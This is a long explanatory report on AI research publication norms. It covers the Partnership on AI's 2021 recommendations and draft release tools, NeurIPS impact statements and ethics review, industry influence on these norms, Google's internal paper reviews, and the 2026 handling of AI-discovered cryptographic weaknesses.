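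The workshop accepted 15 papers, according to Campbell's account. They included Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of NeurIPS authors and the paper by Boyarskaya and her co-authors on failures to imagine harm. Others covered topics such as algorithmic fairness in India and the ethics of testing attacks on AI systems in the physical world.

### Draft tools for authors

PAI also drafted tools for researchers who were unsure whether to publish. One covers the choices of content, timing and audience that Ovadya and Whittlestone had described, and adds conditions of use:

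| Choice | Options in PAI's draft |
|---|---|
| Time | Wait for safeguards, release in stages, fix a date, wait for an outside event, or set a date to reconsider |
| Audience | Share with collaborators, relevant experts, approved applicants or selected journalists |
| Component | Release some of the findings, data, model or code, or let people use the system without seeing how it works |
| License | Limit the purposes for which others may use the work, or forbid them to pass it on |

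A researcher can combine these options. For example, a team might publish its findings in full and release code that trains a small model on one processor, but withhold the code for training across hundreds. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that such measures would often only delay misuse and make it less convenient. These measures also make it harder for other scientists to check the work.

Researchers who delay publishing a paper can lose credit for a discovery. PAI suggested they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the paper's text. The hash would not reveal the contents, but when the paper appeared, anyone could recalculate it and confirm that the researchers had written the text earlier. Alternatively, a conference could accept a paper and agree to publish it later. The researchers would record it in a log of delayed papers that they could show to employers.

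A second draft tool is a list of questions to ask before publication. One is how a science fiction writer would turn the research into a dystopia. More practical questions cover who would want to misuse the work, whether they have the money, data and skill to do it, how they could modify the system, and what that would cost. Researchers using the tool also imagine regretting, a year later, that they published, and then regretting that they did not.

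One question is how soon another group is likely to make the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to leave this out of their reasoning, since every group could use it as an excuse. PAI included it but did not say how much it should count.

PAI also described problems that no author could solve alone. A team might withhold its training data for safety and have its paper rejected by a conference that required public data. A company might delay a release to develop safeguards and lose the market to a competitor without them. A grant might oblige researchers to publish everything, including a danger they discovered halfway through the project. Avoiding these conflicts would take agreement among laboratories, funders and publishers, and PAI hoped to help them reach it.

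### The six recommendations

The white paper asks three groups of people to act:

1. **Researchers should disclose more in their papers.** They should explain what they have contributed and why, what consequences it might have, and how much computing they used. The last figure helps others repeat the work and estimate its environmental cost. It also indicates what a malicious group would need to build something similar.
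2. **Researchers should discuss consequences routinely.** They could hold a seminar on their own project or ask a colleague from another discipline what might go wrong. PAI found that most research institutions had no such habit, and thought these conversations could lead to safer methods or new research questions.
3. **Research leaders should review consequences early.** Managers and senior academics should raise the subject when a project is still an idea, whether through a formal approval process or regular discussions. A team can still change its plans at that stage, so conferences should rarely need to withhold the finished paper.
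4. **Research leaders should commend people who identify harms.** Researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing a grant or client, having a paper rejected, or being overtaken by a rival while a review delays them.
5. **Conferences and journals should include consequences in peer review.** Authors should discuss them somewhere in the submission, and reviewers should assess the discussion. Publications lead to jobs and grants, so publishers have influence over what authors do.
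6. **Conferences and journals should review serious risks separately.** Experts from several disciplines should consider papers that might be too harmful to publish in full, because this takes different skills from judging scientific merit.

PAI pointed to several recent controversies as reasons to act. In 2016, Microsoft suspended its Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its release because it had picked up abusive language from users. In June 2020, a large group of researchers protested a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university had announced that Springer would publish the paper. Springer replied that it had only considered the paper for a conference series and had rejected it, but the dispute showed how a publisher's reputation could suffer.

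### How much to write, and who judges it

Many of the 2020 NeurIPS statements were general enough to fit hundreds of papers. To address this, PAI recommended matching the depth of discussion to the size of the contribution. For instance, every improvement in facial recognition may help governments watch people, so authors can cite an existing account of that danger and concentrate on what their own method makes newly possible. A short statement with a citation may be enough for a minor advance.

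A small advance can still do a lot of harm if it makes a dangerous technology practical for the first time. The Partnership on AI recognized this but thought authors would add little by repeating well-known harms. It left such papers to the separate panel, which could consider delaying publication or withholding details.

The panel and the ordinary reviewers would answer different questions. Reviewers would judge how well authors had considered the consequences of their work, much as they judge whether authors have dealt properly with earlier research. They could criticize a careless discussion without deciding whether the work was too dangerous. Under the Montreal institute's scoring system, by contrast, reviewers would have estimated the danger themselves.

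The panel would consider only papers that were otherwise good enough to accept. It would first look for a safe way to publish, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to approved people. PAI left each venue to work out with the wider community whether the panel or the conference's program chairs should make the final decision.

To protect candid authors, PAI also warned conferences not to base a decision solely on the risks that authors had disclosed, because authors would then learn to hide them. Jessica Hullman raised the same objection to the NeurIPS rules of 2020. PAI's protection is incomplete, because the panel could still use an author's admission as one reason to restrict a paper, and the admission might have brought the paper to its attention. Authors would be safer if the panel also looked for dangers in papers with reassuring statements.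 NeurIPS did something similar in 2021 when it searched all its submissions for sensitive terms.

### A video-manipulation method under the scheme

PAI used video manipulation as an example of research with clear risks. Filmmakers could use it to swap actors' faces, but others could use it to make fake sexual videos of people without their consent. Suppose a laboratory is working on a method that needs only one photograph of a person, while earlier methods needed several minutes of video.

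The laboratory's director would ask about misuse at the start. The team might decide to develop a detector alongside the method and to plan for a limited release. In the paper, they could cite earlier work on the general dangers of fake video, but they would need to explain that an abuser could now target almost anyone with a photograph online, not only celebrities with hours of footage. They would also report the computing required, because far more people could misuse the method if an ordinary home computer was enough.

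Ordinary reviewers would check whether the authors had discussed these points. A thorough account would meet the standard even if it was alarming, but a sentence saying that any video technology can be abused would not. The separate panel would then consider the danger and might recommend publishing the paper and the detector but giving the trained model only to approved researchers.

Suppose another team makes a small improvement in how the method draws hair. The team could cite the earlier discussion and add a line of its own. But if unnatural hair had been the last sign viewers could use to recognize a fake, the improvement might matter a great deal. Reviewers would have to realize this and send the paper to the panel.

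The scheme sets no threshold at which the panel should refuse a paper. The panel's review may also come too late, because many authors post their paper and model online when they submit them, and the conference could then withhold only its own approval.

### PAI's own list of risks

PAI described six ways its recommendations might go wrong. They provide a useful test of the design, and NeurIPS has since produced some evidence.

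Authors and reviewers might spend more time on the process than it was worth. Most authors would not have to write a long essay if the discussion matched the contribution, and a separate panel would see only a small share of papers. NeurIPS recruited enough ethics reviewers for its flagged papers in 2021, so a large conference can find them. But PAI's recommendations would also give ordinary reviewers another task on every paper. PAI proposed a database of experts who could help, but admitted that some would have no employer to pay for their time.

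PAI warned that authors would resent slow reviews, unclear standards and unexplained decisions. It supported Prunkl and colleagues' call for venues to publish example statements, but it provided no examples itself, only a list of other groups' guides and exercises. The most common complaint in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey was that nobody knew how reviewers would judge a statement, and PAI left each conference to address this.

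People might wrongly assume that a paper is safe because it passed review. Repeated discussion during a project gives a team more chances to notice a danger, and a panel from several disciplines can catch some that the authors miss, but neither can show how many dangers remain unnoticed.

**Perverse incentives.** Authors might play down their contribution so that they could write less about its risks, but reviewers are unlikely to accept a paper that claims to contribute little. PAI was also concerned that companies might discuss minor problems to distract from their main business. A panel could object only if it knew enough about that business. An author's account of possible abuses might also give criminals ideas. PAI suggested showing such passages to reviewers and removing them before publication, though this would also keep the warning from readers who could use it.

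Openness could be lost if researchers avoided basic science that had no obvious benefit, or if reviewers rejected harmless work. PAI tried to prevent this by making restriction a rare exception to disclosure, but it did not define when the exception should apply.

**Subjectivity.** People and cultures disagree about what is harmful. PAI suggested using human rights law as a common reference, and expected practice to make reviewers more consistent. The 2021 NeurIPS ethics reviews give some reason for doubt. Pairs of specialist ethics reviewers often disagreed, especially about whether authors had adequately acknowledged an ethical issue, and PAI wanted ordinary reviewers to make a very similar judgment. Clear criteria might help ordinary reviewers agree more often.

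### What the white paper left out

PAI concentrated on the moment of publication because it worked closely with researchers and publishers. It said little about funders, although they can ask for changes before a project begins. For example, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply for certain funding to identify risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them.

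The white paper also left product deployment for later work. PAI acknowledged that the line between publishing research and launching a product is often unclear in AI. A company can offer a model to millions of customers without submitting a paper, so no reviewer will read about its consequences. PAI contrasted AI with aviation, which has established safety standards and ways to hold companies accountable.

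It also left open how to handle research that companies edit before publication. It suggested that authors might report such edits, but did not specify how a conference would enforce this.

The rest of the scheme also lacked enforcement. PAI did not propose to check whether laboratories followed the recommendations, ask its members to report on their progress, or penalize those that did nothing. It also stated that the white paper did not represent any particular member's views. A company could therefore belong to PAI and help write the recommendations without following any of them.

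### Who used the recommendations

The clearest case is Meta, which released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to researchers in May 2022. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, attributes Meta's disclosures to PAI's recommendations for individual researchers and to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* also credits both.

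Meta published its code and the logbook its engineers kept during training. These showed how much computing the model took and how much work people had to do when equipment failed or training became unstable. Estimates of a model's carbon emissions often assume nothing goes wrong, so the logbook gave outsiders a more realistic basis for them. In *Recommendations in Practice*, the Partnership on AI presented the release as an application of its advice.

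PAI probably influenced what Meta disclosed, but Meta likely had other reasons too. PAI had asked for the amount of computing used, not a full logbook. PAI had also consulted Meta, one of its members, so the recommendations may have reflected what some of Meta's researchers already wanted. The Next Web (2022) pointed out that Meta could benefit from unpaid outsiders finding flaws in the model, and that openness might soften criticism of its secrecy.

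The other case is the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, which announced in 2021 that it would ask for an ethical statement in papers on identifying people and on related sensitive data. According to *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), the journal's editorial cited the white paper. Liesbeth Venema of the journal had contributed to the white paper, so here too the influence may have gone both ways. The rule was narrower than PAI's recommendation, which covered consequences of every kind.

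Both cases concern what authors write or disclose. There is no public evidence that PAI led any laboratory to review projects earlier or any conference to set up a separate panel. NeurIPS had introduced its impact statement, ethics review and 2021 checklist before the white paper appeared, and PAI cited the statement and checklist as examples. Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford did start internal reviews, but reportedly under the influence of NeurIPS.

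### PAI's later work

In *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), Whittlestone and Ovadya had called for regular workshops on research norms at all the major AI conferences. PAI took a step toward this on February 16, 2022, by holding an online workshop for conference organizers together with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British one. The participants included Samy Bengio and Deborah Raji, who had run the 2021 NeurIPS ethics review, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, one of the program chairs who had introduced the 2020 statement.

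CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022) describes five ideas from the workshop:

- Combine checklists with open-ended statements, since a checklist prompts authors to start thinking but may cause them to overlook anything not on it.
- Train authors and reviewers through exercises instead of lectures.
- Invite people affected by AI to conferences, and pay them for their time.
- Give awards for technically strong papers that handle ethics well.
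- Let authors revise and resubmit papers, or submit them throughout the year, so that they have more time to think.

Kristy Milland, who had labeled data for AI researchers through an online marketplace before training as a lawyer, influenced the proposal to involve affected people. She asked researchers to treat data labelers as human subjects and to disclose their pay and conditions. The workshop's participants favored rewards over punishments, and CIFAR presented all the ideas as options for organizers to try.

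In December 2022, PAI staff and eight outside co-authors wrote that few venues had taken up ethics review. Leading computer-vision conferences had not introduced it, even though their research was closer to practical uses than much of the work at NeurIPS. Srikumar and colleagues called for more studies of whether such reviews worked, more experiments in different branches of AI, and regular meetings where organizers could compare results. They thought venues might find it easier to start with voluntary statements. Authors would then have less reason to game the process, but many would probably write nothing, as happened at NeurIPS once it stopped requiring a separate statement.

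PAI then turned to the subject it had postponed in 2021. On October 24, 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, it released draft guidance on deploying foundation models, large models that others can adapt for many uses. People from Meta, Microsoft, universities and civil-society groups had worked on the draft, which was for companies that develop such models (Partnership on AI, 2023). After public comments, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also covered companies that adapt models, host them for download or build applications with them. PAI paid particular attention to models with openly available weights. Much of the GPT-2 dispute had been about whether to publish weights, which PAI was now treating as a question for a whole chain of companies instead of a single research team.

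PAI has also continued to ask companies for more disclosure. In 2026 it studied whether developers shared information about how people used their models, the models' effects on society, incidents and user reports. A few leading organizations were working out what to share, but the rest were slow to start, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The public knew more than before about how people used the models and how the models might affect jobs, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

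The work on publication norms itself seems to have stopped. In September 2026, PAI's project page still listed the 2021 white paper as the project's result and the release tools as works in progress, and it described the 2020 NeurIPS requirement as recent. PAI had asked for comments to guide future versions of the recommendations, but it does not appear to have published a revision. Rosie Campbell, who had led the writing, had moved to OpenAI by December 2022.

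## How much industry staff shaped the norms

People can influence a norm by proposing it, drafting it, deciding to adopt it, applying it, or later weakening or dropping it. Industry staff here means people employed by companies that develop AI, even if they also hold university posts. They had their greatest influence on decisions, and at NeurIPS they held most of the leading posts in both 2020 and 2021. Academics and nonprofit staff proposed more of the ideas and did much of the drafting. Companies had their greatest power outside the shared norms, because they decided what their own employees could publish.

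The table gives people's employers at the time.

| Norm | Proposed | Drafted | Decided | Applied | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | OpenAI, a year after a report with 26 authors, 3 of them at OpenAI | OpenAI staff, with outside comments | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI released the full model after nine months |
| Broader impact statement, 2020 | 12 computer scientists, 3 with company posts | 5 conference chairs signed the rule, 3 of them at companies | The same chairs | Authors and volunteer reviewers | 2021 program chairs, 3 of 4 at companies |
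| Ethics review, 2020 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known; a DeepMind researcher chaired the pilot | Program chairs, 2 of 4 at companies in 2020 and 3 of 4 in 2021 | 22 ethics reviewers in 2020, 105 in 2021 | Still in use, with fewer rejections in 2021 |
| Paper checklist, 2021 | Program chairs, building on earlier checklists | The same chairs, 3 of 4 at companies | The same chairs | Authors and volunteer reviewers | Still in use, and stricter |
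| Partnership on AI's white paper, 2021 | Partnership on AI, after early work with OpenAI | Its staff, with help from 29 outsiders, 10 at companies | Partnership on AI | One company and one journal are known to have cited it | No revision |

These counts are a rough guide to influence. One chair who writes a rule may shape it more than ten people who comment on it, and the public record rarely shows who wrote which sentence.

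### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI designed GPT-2's staged release, carried it out and ended it. Academics such as Crootof and Dafoe commented on a draft of the announcement, but OpenAI did not have to act on their comments.

The broader impact statement came mostly from universities. Nine of the Hecht proposal's twelve authors, including Hecht, gave only university affiliations in 2018. By May 2021, Partnership on AI listed him under both Northwestern and Microsoft. He therefore counts as an academic for the proposal and as industry staff for his comments on the white paper.

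Academics and independent researchers, such as Crootof, Whittlestone, Shevlane, Dafoe and Ovadya, also wrote most of the analysis of these norms. Of the five organizers of the December 2020 workshop on broader impacts, only Solon Barocas worked for a company, and he had a post at Cornell University too.

The first systematic assessment of the NeurIPS statement, by Prunkl and colleagues, gives Oxford affiliations for all six authors, but printed affiliations can omit a company job. Jan Leike is listed only under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though he was also a company researcher and moved from DeepMind to OpenAI around the time the article came out.

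Prunkl and colleagues described the NeurIPS requirement as "governance from within," in which a scientific community develops and applies its own rules. In machine learning, that community includes many company researchers. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) examined almost 11,000 papers from five years of NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They found that collaborations between universities and companies were growing and that authors rarely disclosed conflicts of interest. Terms related to social impact appeared about as often in industry papers as in academic ones.

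The Partnership on AI (PAI) cited this study in its white paper. PAI decided not to distinguish in general between academic and industry research, partly because peer reviewers work in corporate laboratories too. That made sense for advice on writing papers, but it also meant that PAI said little about problems specific to companies, such as a manager who wants to remove an unflattering result.

### Who helped write PAI's white paper

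Rosie Campbell, of PAI's staff, led the project and the writing. PAI thanked nine outsiders for significant contributions. Two of them, Ben Zevenbergen of Google and Grace Abuhamad of ServiceNow, worked at companies. Abuhamad had surveyed NeurIPS authors while working at Element AI, which ServiceNow bought. The other seven worked independently or for universities, nonprofits, a British government body or the journal Nature Machine Intelligence.

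PAI thanked another 20 people for feedback, eight of them at companies. That makes ten industry staff among the 29, including Barocas and Hecht, who also held university posts. Four of the ten worked at Google or DeepMind, three at Microsoft, and one each at Facebook, OpenAI and ServiceNow. Nobody on the list was from Amazon, Apple or IBM, although all three had helped fund PAI from the start.

Industry staff were 34 percent of the contributors thanked. Companies were 17 of the Partnership on AI's 98 partners in 2020, or 17 percent, according to its annual report. The other partners were 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions and three media organizations. Industry's share of the contributors was therefore about twice its share of the partners. This may mean only that the subject mattered more to organizations that publish AI research than to, say, a civil-rights group.

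The acknowledgements cannot show whose advice PAI took, because someone who suggested one example gets the same credit as someone who changed a recommendation. PAI also stated that contributors did not necessarily share their employers' views.

### Who decided at NeurIPS

When NeurIPS introduced the impact statement, three of its five general and program chairs worked in industry. The general chair, Hugo Larochelle, worked at Google. According to NeurIPS (2020), two of the four program chairs, who ran the review process, worked at companies (Marc'Aurelio Ranzato at Facebook and Raia Hadsell at DeepMind), and the other two were academics (Maria-Florina Balcan of Carnegie Mellon University and Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University).

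NeurIPS listed 33 members on its full organizing committee. Fourteen worked for Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft or a lab IBM runs with MIT, and four of them also had a university post. Another two worked for MathWorks, which sells software to engineers. Most committee members organized things such as workshops, tutorials and social events, so they had no obvious part in the ethics rules.

Iason Gabriel of DeepMind had a part in shaping the norms. He appears on the committee list as the ethics advisor, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that he chaired the pilot ethics review. He was overseeing ethical questions at a conference where his employer regularly published, but the program chairs made the final decisions, including the decision to reject four papers.

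In 2021, industry staff had a larger majority among the program chairs, who replaced the statement with a checklist. Alina Beygelzimer worked at Yahoo, Yann Dauphin at Google and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan at Microsoft. Percy Liang of Stanford University was the only academic. Ranzato became general chair and led the work on the conference's ethics guidelines.

The two ethics review chairs for NeurIPS 2021 were Samy Bengio, who moved from Google to Apple that spring, and Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation. They and the four program chairs considered the most serious cases, including the one main-track paper that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds. Four of the six worked at companies.

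### Whether the chairs' employers mattered

Chairs volunteer as individuals, and no public evidence shows that a company directed any of them. The 2020 chairs also adopted rules that could embarrass their employers, requiring company authors to discuss possible harms from their work and university authors to disclose money and equipment from companies. A company protecting itself would have had little reason to ask for either rule, although it might have welcomed a mild requirement as proof that the field could regulate itself.

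The decision to drop the statement in 2021 is harder to interpret. It removed a place where company authors had to write publicly about harm. But the chairs said they were responding to authors' wishes, and academics such as Roger Grosse had also criticized the statement, so a committee of professors alone might have made the same change.

Company employees can also influence a rule without instructions from their employer, by bringing assumptions from work. Many of the industry researchers whom Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed in 2023 thought product teams were responsible for the effects of their research. A chair with that view might prefer rules about what a paper discloses to rules about what a laboratory should build. But a conference controls only papers, so a chair from a university would probably focus on them too.

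One could test industry staff's influence on the norms by comparing conferences led mainly by company staff with similar ones led mainly by academics. No one appears to have done so.

Industry staff had less control over how the rules worked in practice. Thousands of reviewers applied them, and NeurIPS recruited many of its 2021 ethics reviewers from outside machine learning. Authors decided how seriously to take the impact statement. Academics wrote short ones just as company researchers did, so company influence cannot be the main reason the statements were thin.

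### PAI's money and board

Companies had a formal role in the Partnership on AI (PAI). Its founding companies first supported it with multi-year grants, and every company that joins makes an annual contribution. An undated PAI page also lists six philanthropic funders, including the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) classifies companies' main gifts as general support, which donors cannot reserve for a particular project. *Creating Impact Through Community* (PAI, 2021) presents this rule as a safeguard for the organization's independence. The rule keeps a company from paying for a study it wants, but it gives less protection against pressure from a company that dislikes a study, since that company could still stop giving to PAI altogether.

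The Partnership on AI (PAI) received $7.72 million in 2020, all from contributions and grants, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). It spent $8.48 million, about two-thirds of it on staff. It ended the year with about $12 million in net assets, enough to cover more than a year's spending, so it could probably have survived losing one donor. The summary of the return does not separate company money from foundation money, so it does not show how much PAI depended on either.

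The return lists all ten voting directors as independent. On this tax form, independence depends mainly on whether a director receives pay from the organization or does business with it, so an employee of a company that funds PAI can qualify.

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organizations, which here include universities. Companies therefore had half the board seats while making up 17 percent of the partners. Google and DeepMind shared one seat, alternating each year. *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* shows that Eric Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, chaired the board in December 2020, five months before the white paper came out.

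The board approves PAI's overall research plans and decides which organizations may join. Directors do not decide what an individual project concludes, even if its recommendations would hurt the founding companies' profits. If PAI followed this rule, the board did not edit the six recommendations. Company directors still had a say in which subjects PAI studied, but they could not outvote the nonprofit directors, who had as many seats.

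These arrangements have hardly changed, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, but the people have changed. The organization's *Annual Report 2025* names Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair and Helen King of Google DeepMind as a new director.

PAI's recommendations were voluntary, which suited companies, but a nonprofit with no power over its members would probably have chosen voluntary advice anyway. PAI also recommended that researchers report how much computing they had used, which went against a common commercial interest because competitors can use that figure to estimate costs.

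### Access Now's resignation

The strongest criticism of companies' role in PAI came from one of its partners. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, the group said civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI. The group had found no evidence that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil-society groups regularly.

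Access Now also disagreed with PAI about policy. It wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it did not expect PAI ever to agree. PAI had published educational material on facial recognition but taken no position on its use. Amazon and Microsoft, both PAI members, were well known for selling the technology.

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing how an industry works takes a long time and that PAI had been running programs for only two years. As signs of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect fake videos, and work on fairness and transparency involving companies she declined to name. She said PAI had not taken a position on facial recognition because it chose subjects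 where it could have the most effect.

Both sides had a point. A body that seeks agreement between companies that sell a product and groups that want to ban it will rarely endorse the ban. Lyons was also right that two years was a short time. But outsiders could not check her claim that PAI had influenced companies without knowing which companies had changed what.

The resignation is indirect evidence about publication norms, since the letter does not mention them. Most nonprofit partners also stayed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported bans on facial recognition, still appeared in PAI's next annual report. VentureBeat noted that PAI seldom disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. The white paper on publication was unusually open in this respect, listing 29 names and their employers.

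### People who changed employers

Several people who worked on these norms later took jobs at AI companies. Campbell and Steven Adler went to OpenAI. Adler, Leibowicz and colleagues had written PAI's account of the dinner it held with OpenAI in March 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe, who had analyzed who gains from publication, moved from Oxford to DeepMind. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped announce GPT-2, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

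Someone's later job does not prove that the employer influenced their earlier work. Few people knew much about publication norms in 2021, so a company looking for that knowledge had few candidates. It may have hired them for their views, in which case the norms influenced the company. People also moved in other directions. Peter Eckersley, third author on the account of the dinner, had come to PAI from EFF, which strongly criticized how OpenAI handled GPT-2.

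Someone who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to criticize it, so the concern is reasonable. Evidence for it would have to date from when the work was done, such as a job offer during drafting or a criticism dropped between drafts. No such evidence is public for any of these people. Shevlane and Dafoe's article does not read like an attempt to please a future employer. It supported caution about publishing, which a company might use to justify secrecy, but it also rejected OpenAI's argument that others would soon publish the same thing.

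Ties at the time of the work are better evidence of industry influence than jobs taken later. OpenAI co-hosted the dinner that Adler helped write up, but it is not publicly known to have commissioned anything from Shevlane and Dafoe. The dinner probably shaped PAI's early questions more than any later job did.

### Google's review of its own papers

The shared norms covered what authors should add to a paper and how a conference should judge it. A company could change an employee's paper before submission or stop the employee from submitting it.

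In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers writing a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that this did not mean hiding from real problems.

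In a review like this, a public-relations department protects the company, whereas the Partnership on AI (PAI) wanted reviewers to protect the public when it recommended early review the following May. The two kinds of review could look much alike to an outsider, because both consider sensitive work before publication and involve people other than the researchers. PAI acknowledged that companies rarely published details of their internal reviews, so it was often unclear whether they considered effects on society.

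The report appeared three weeks after a dispute over one paper became public. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written the paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. It discussed risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they learn from text on the web. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. On December 2, Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

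Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, gave the company's account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper internally only a day before their deadline, while reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

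Authors can usually add missing references in a revision without having to withdraw the paper. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Dean's criticism may have been sincere, but Google was also judging a paper about the risks of a technology it was developing and using.

No NeurIPS rule could have settled this dispute. Conference reviewers see only the version a company has allowed its employees to submit, so they cannot tell whether someone has removed a paragraph about harm. Even if conferences made authors disclose corporate edits, as PAI had suggested, the public would still not learn about papers a company had blocked.

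### Company publication decisions since 2022

In May 2022, Meta released its OPT-175B language model to researchers, one of the more open decisions of this period. The same month, Google described Imagen, a program that makes images from written descriptions, but withheld its code and offered no public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the social biases in the training data. In August, Stability AI released the weights of a comparable program, Stable Diffusion, so withholding Imagen did not keep image generators from the public.

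Commercial competition became much stronger after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4. The report included test results and a discussion of safety, but left out the model's size, training data, training method and the amount of computing used. OpenAI said it omitted these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications."

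OpenAI gave both reasons in one sentence, so readers could not tell how much each mattered. Crootof had described this pretext problem in 2019, although in this case OpenAI admitted the commercial motive. OpenAI was also a partner of PAI, which had asked researchers to report the computing they used. In 2019 OpenAI had at least disclosed GPT-2's size.

Google became more restrictive too. According to the Washington Post, Dean told staff in February 2023 that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In 2025, current and former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. They described a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically important, and said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. These accounts come largely from unnamed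 employees, so they may not be typical of all the company's research, but they describe a policy meant mainly to protect a competitive advantage.

While a company delays a paper for commercial reasons, conference reviewers don't see it, however good the conference's ethics rules are, and outsiders cannot check the work or build on it.

Some later restrictions were closer to those discussed in 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As with GPT-2, OpenAI set the threshold and chose the testers. It now had more at stake commercially because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

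### The cryptographic findings of 2026

By 2026, AI models could find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Companies then had to decide whether to publish results that might help attackers break into systems.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to be safe from future quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified form of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published further results on lattice-based cryptography, a leading basis for the new generation of encryption. An attack based on them would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

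Other discoveries did affect systems in use, and the companies kept those private. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted a joint statement on their websites. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

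The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The standards for these methods use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses.

This case fits coordinated disclosure much better than GPT-2 did, because a remedy exists that the people who run affected systems can adopt. The public warning gives them reason to hurry, and withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to use the same discoveries. But the flaws are in the mathematics itself, so no single company can issue a fix the way a browser maker can. Organizations have to replace the cryptography in their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish this in several years and now aim for the first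 half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably need longer, and their systems will be exposed if someone else finds the weaknesses before they finish.

The companies acknowledged that other laboratories, including foreign ones, might do so. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this possibility makes secrecy less valuable. Secrecy may still be quite valuable here, because few organizations have comparable models and the delay gives defenders time to act.

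The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for a similar approach in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She called responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to respond, but she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself. She wrote that mathematical discoveries would not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The companies cited the article in defense of continuing their research. Goldwasser is a professor at MIT and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

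She also wanted AI laboratories and security agencies to coordinate with the cryptographic research community. The joint statement describes close consultation with the government but mentions none with academic cryptographers. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried to break it and published their findings. Outside researchers could not check how serious the weaknesses were or whether the companies had withheld more than necessary, and the companies gave no date for publishing the details.
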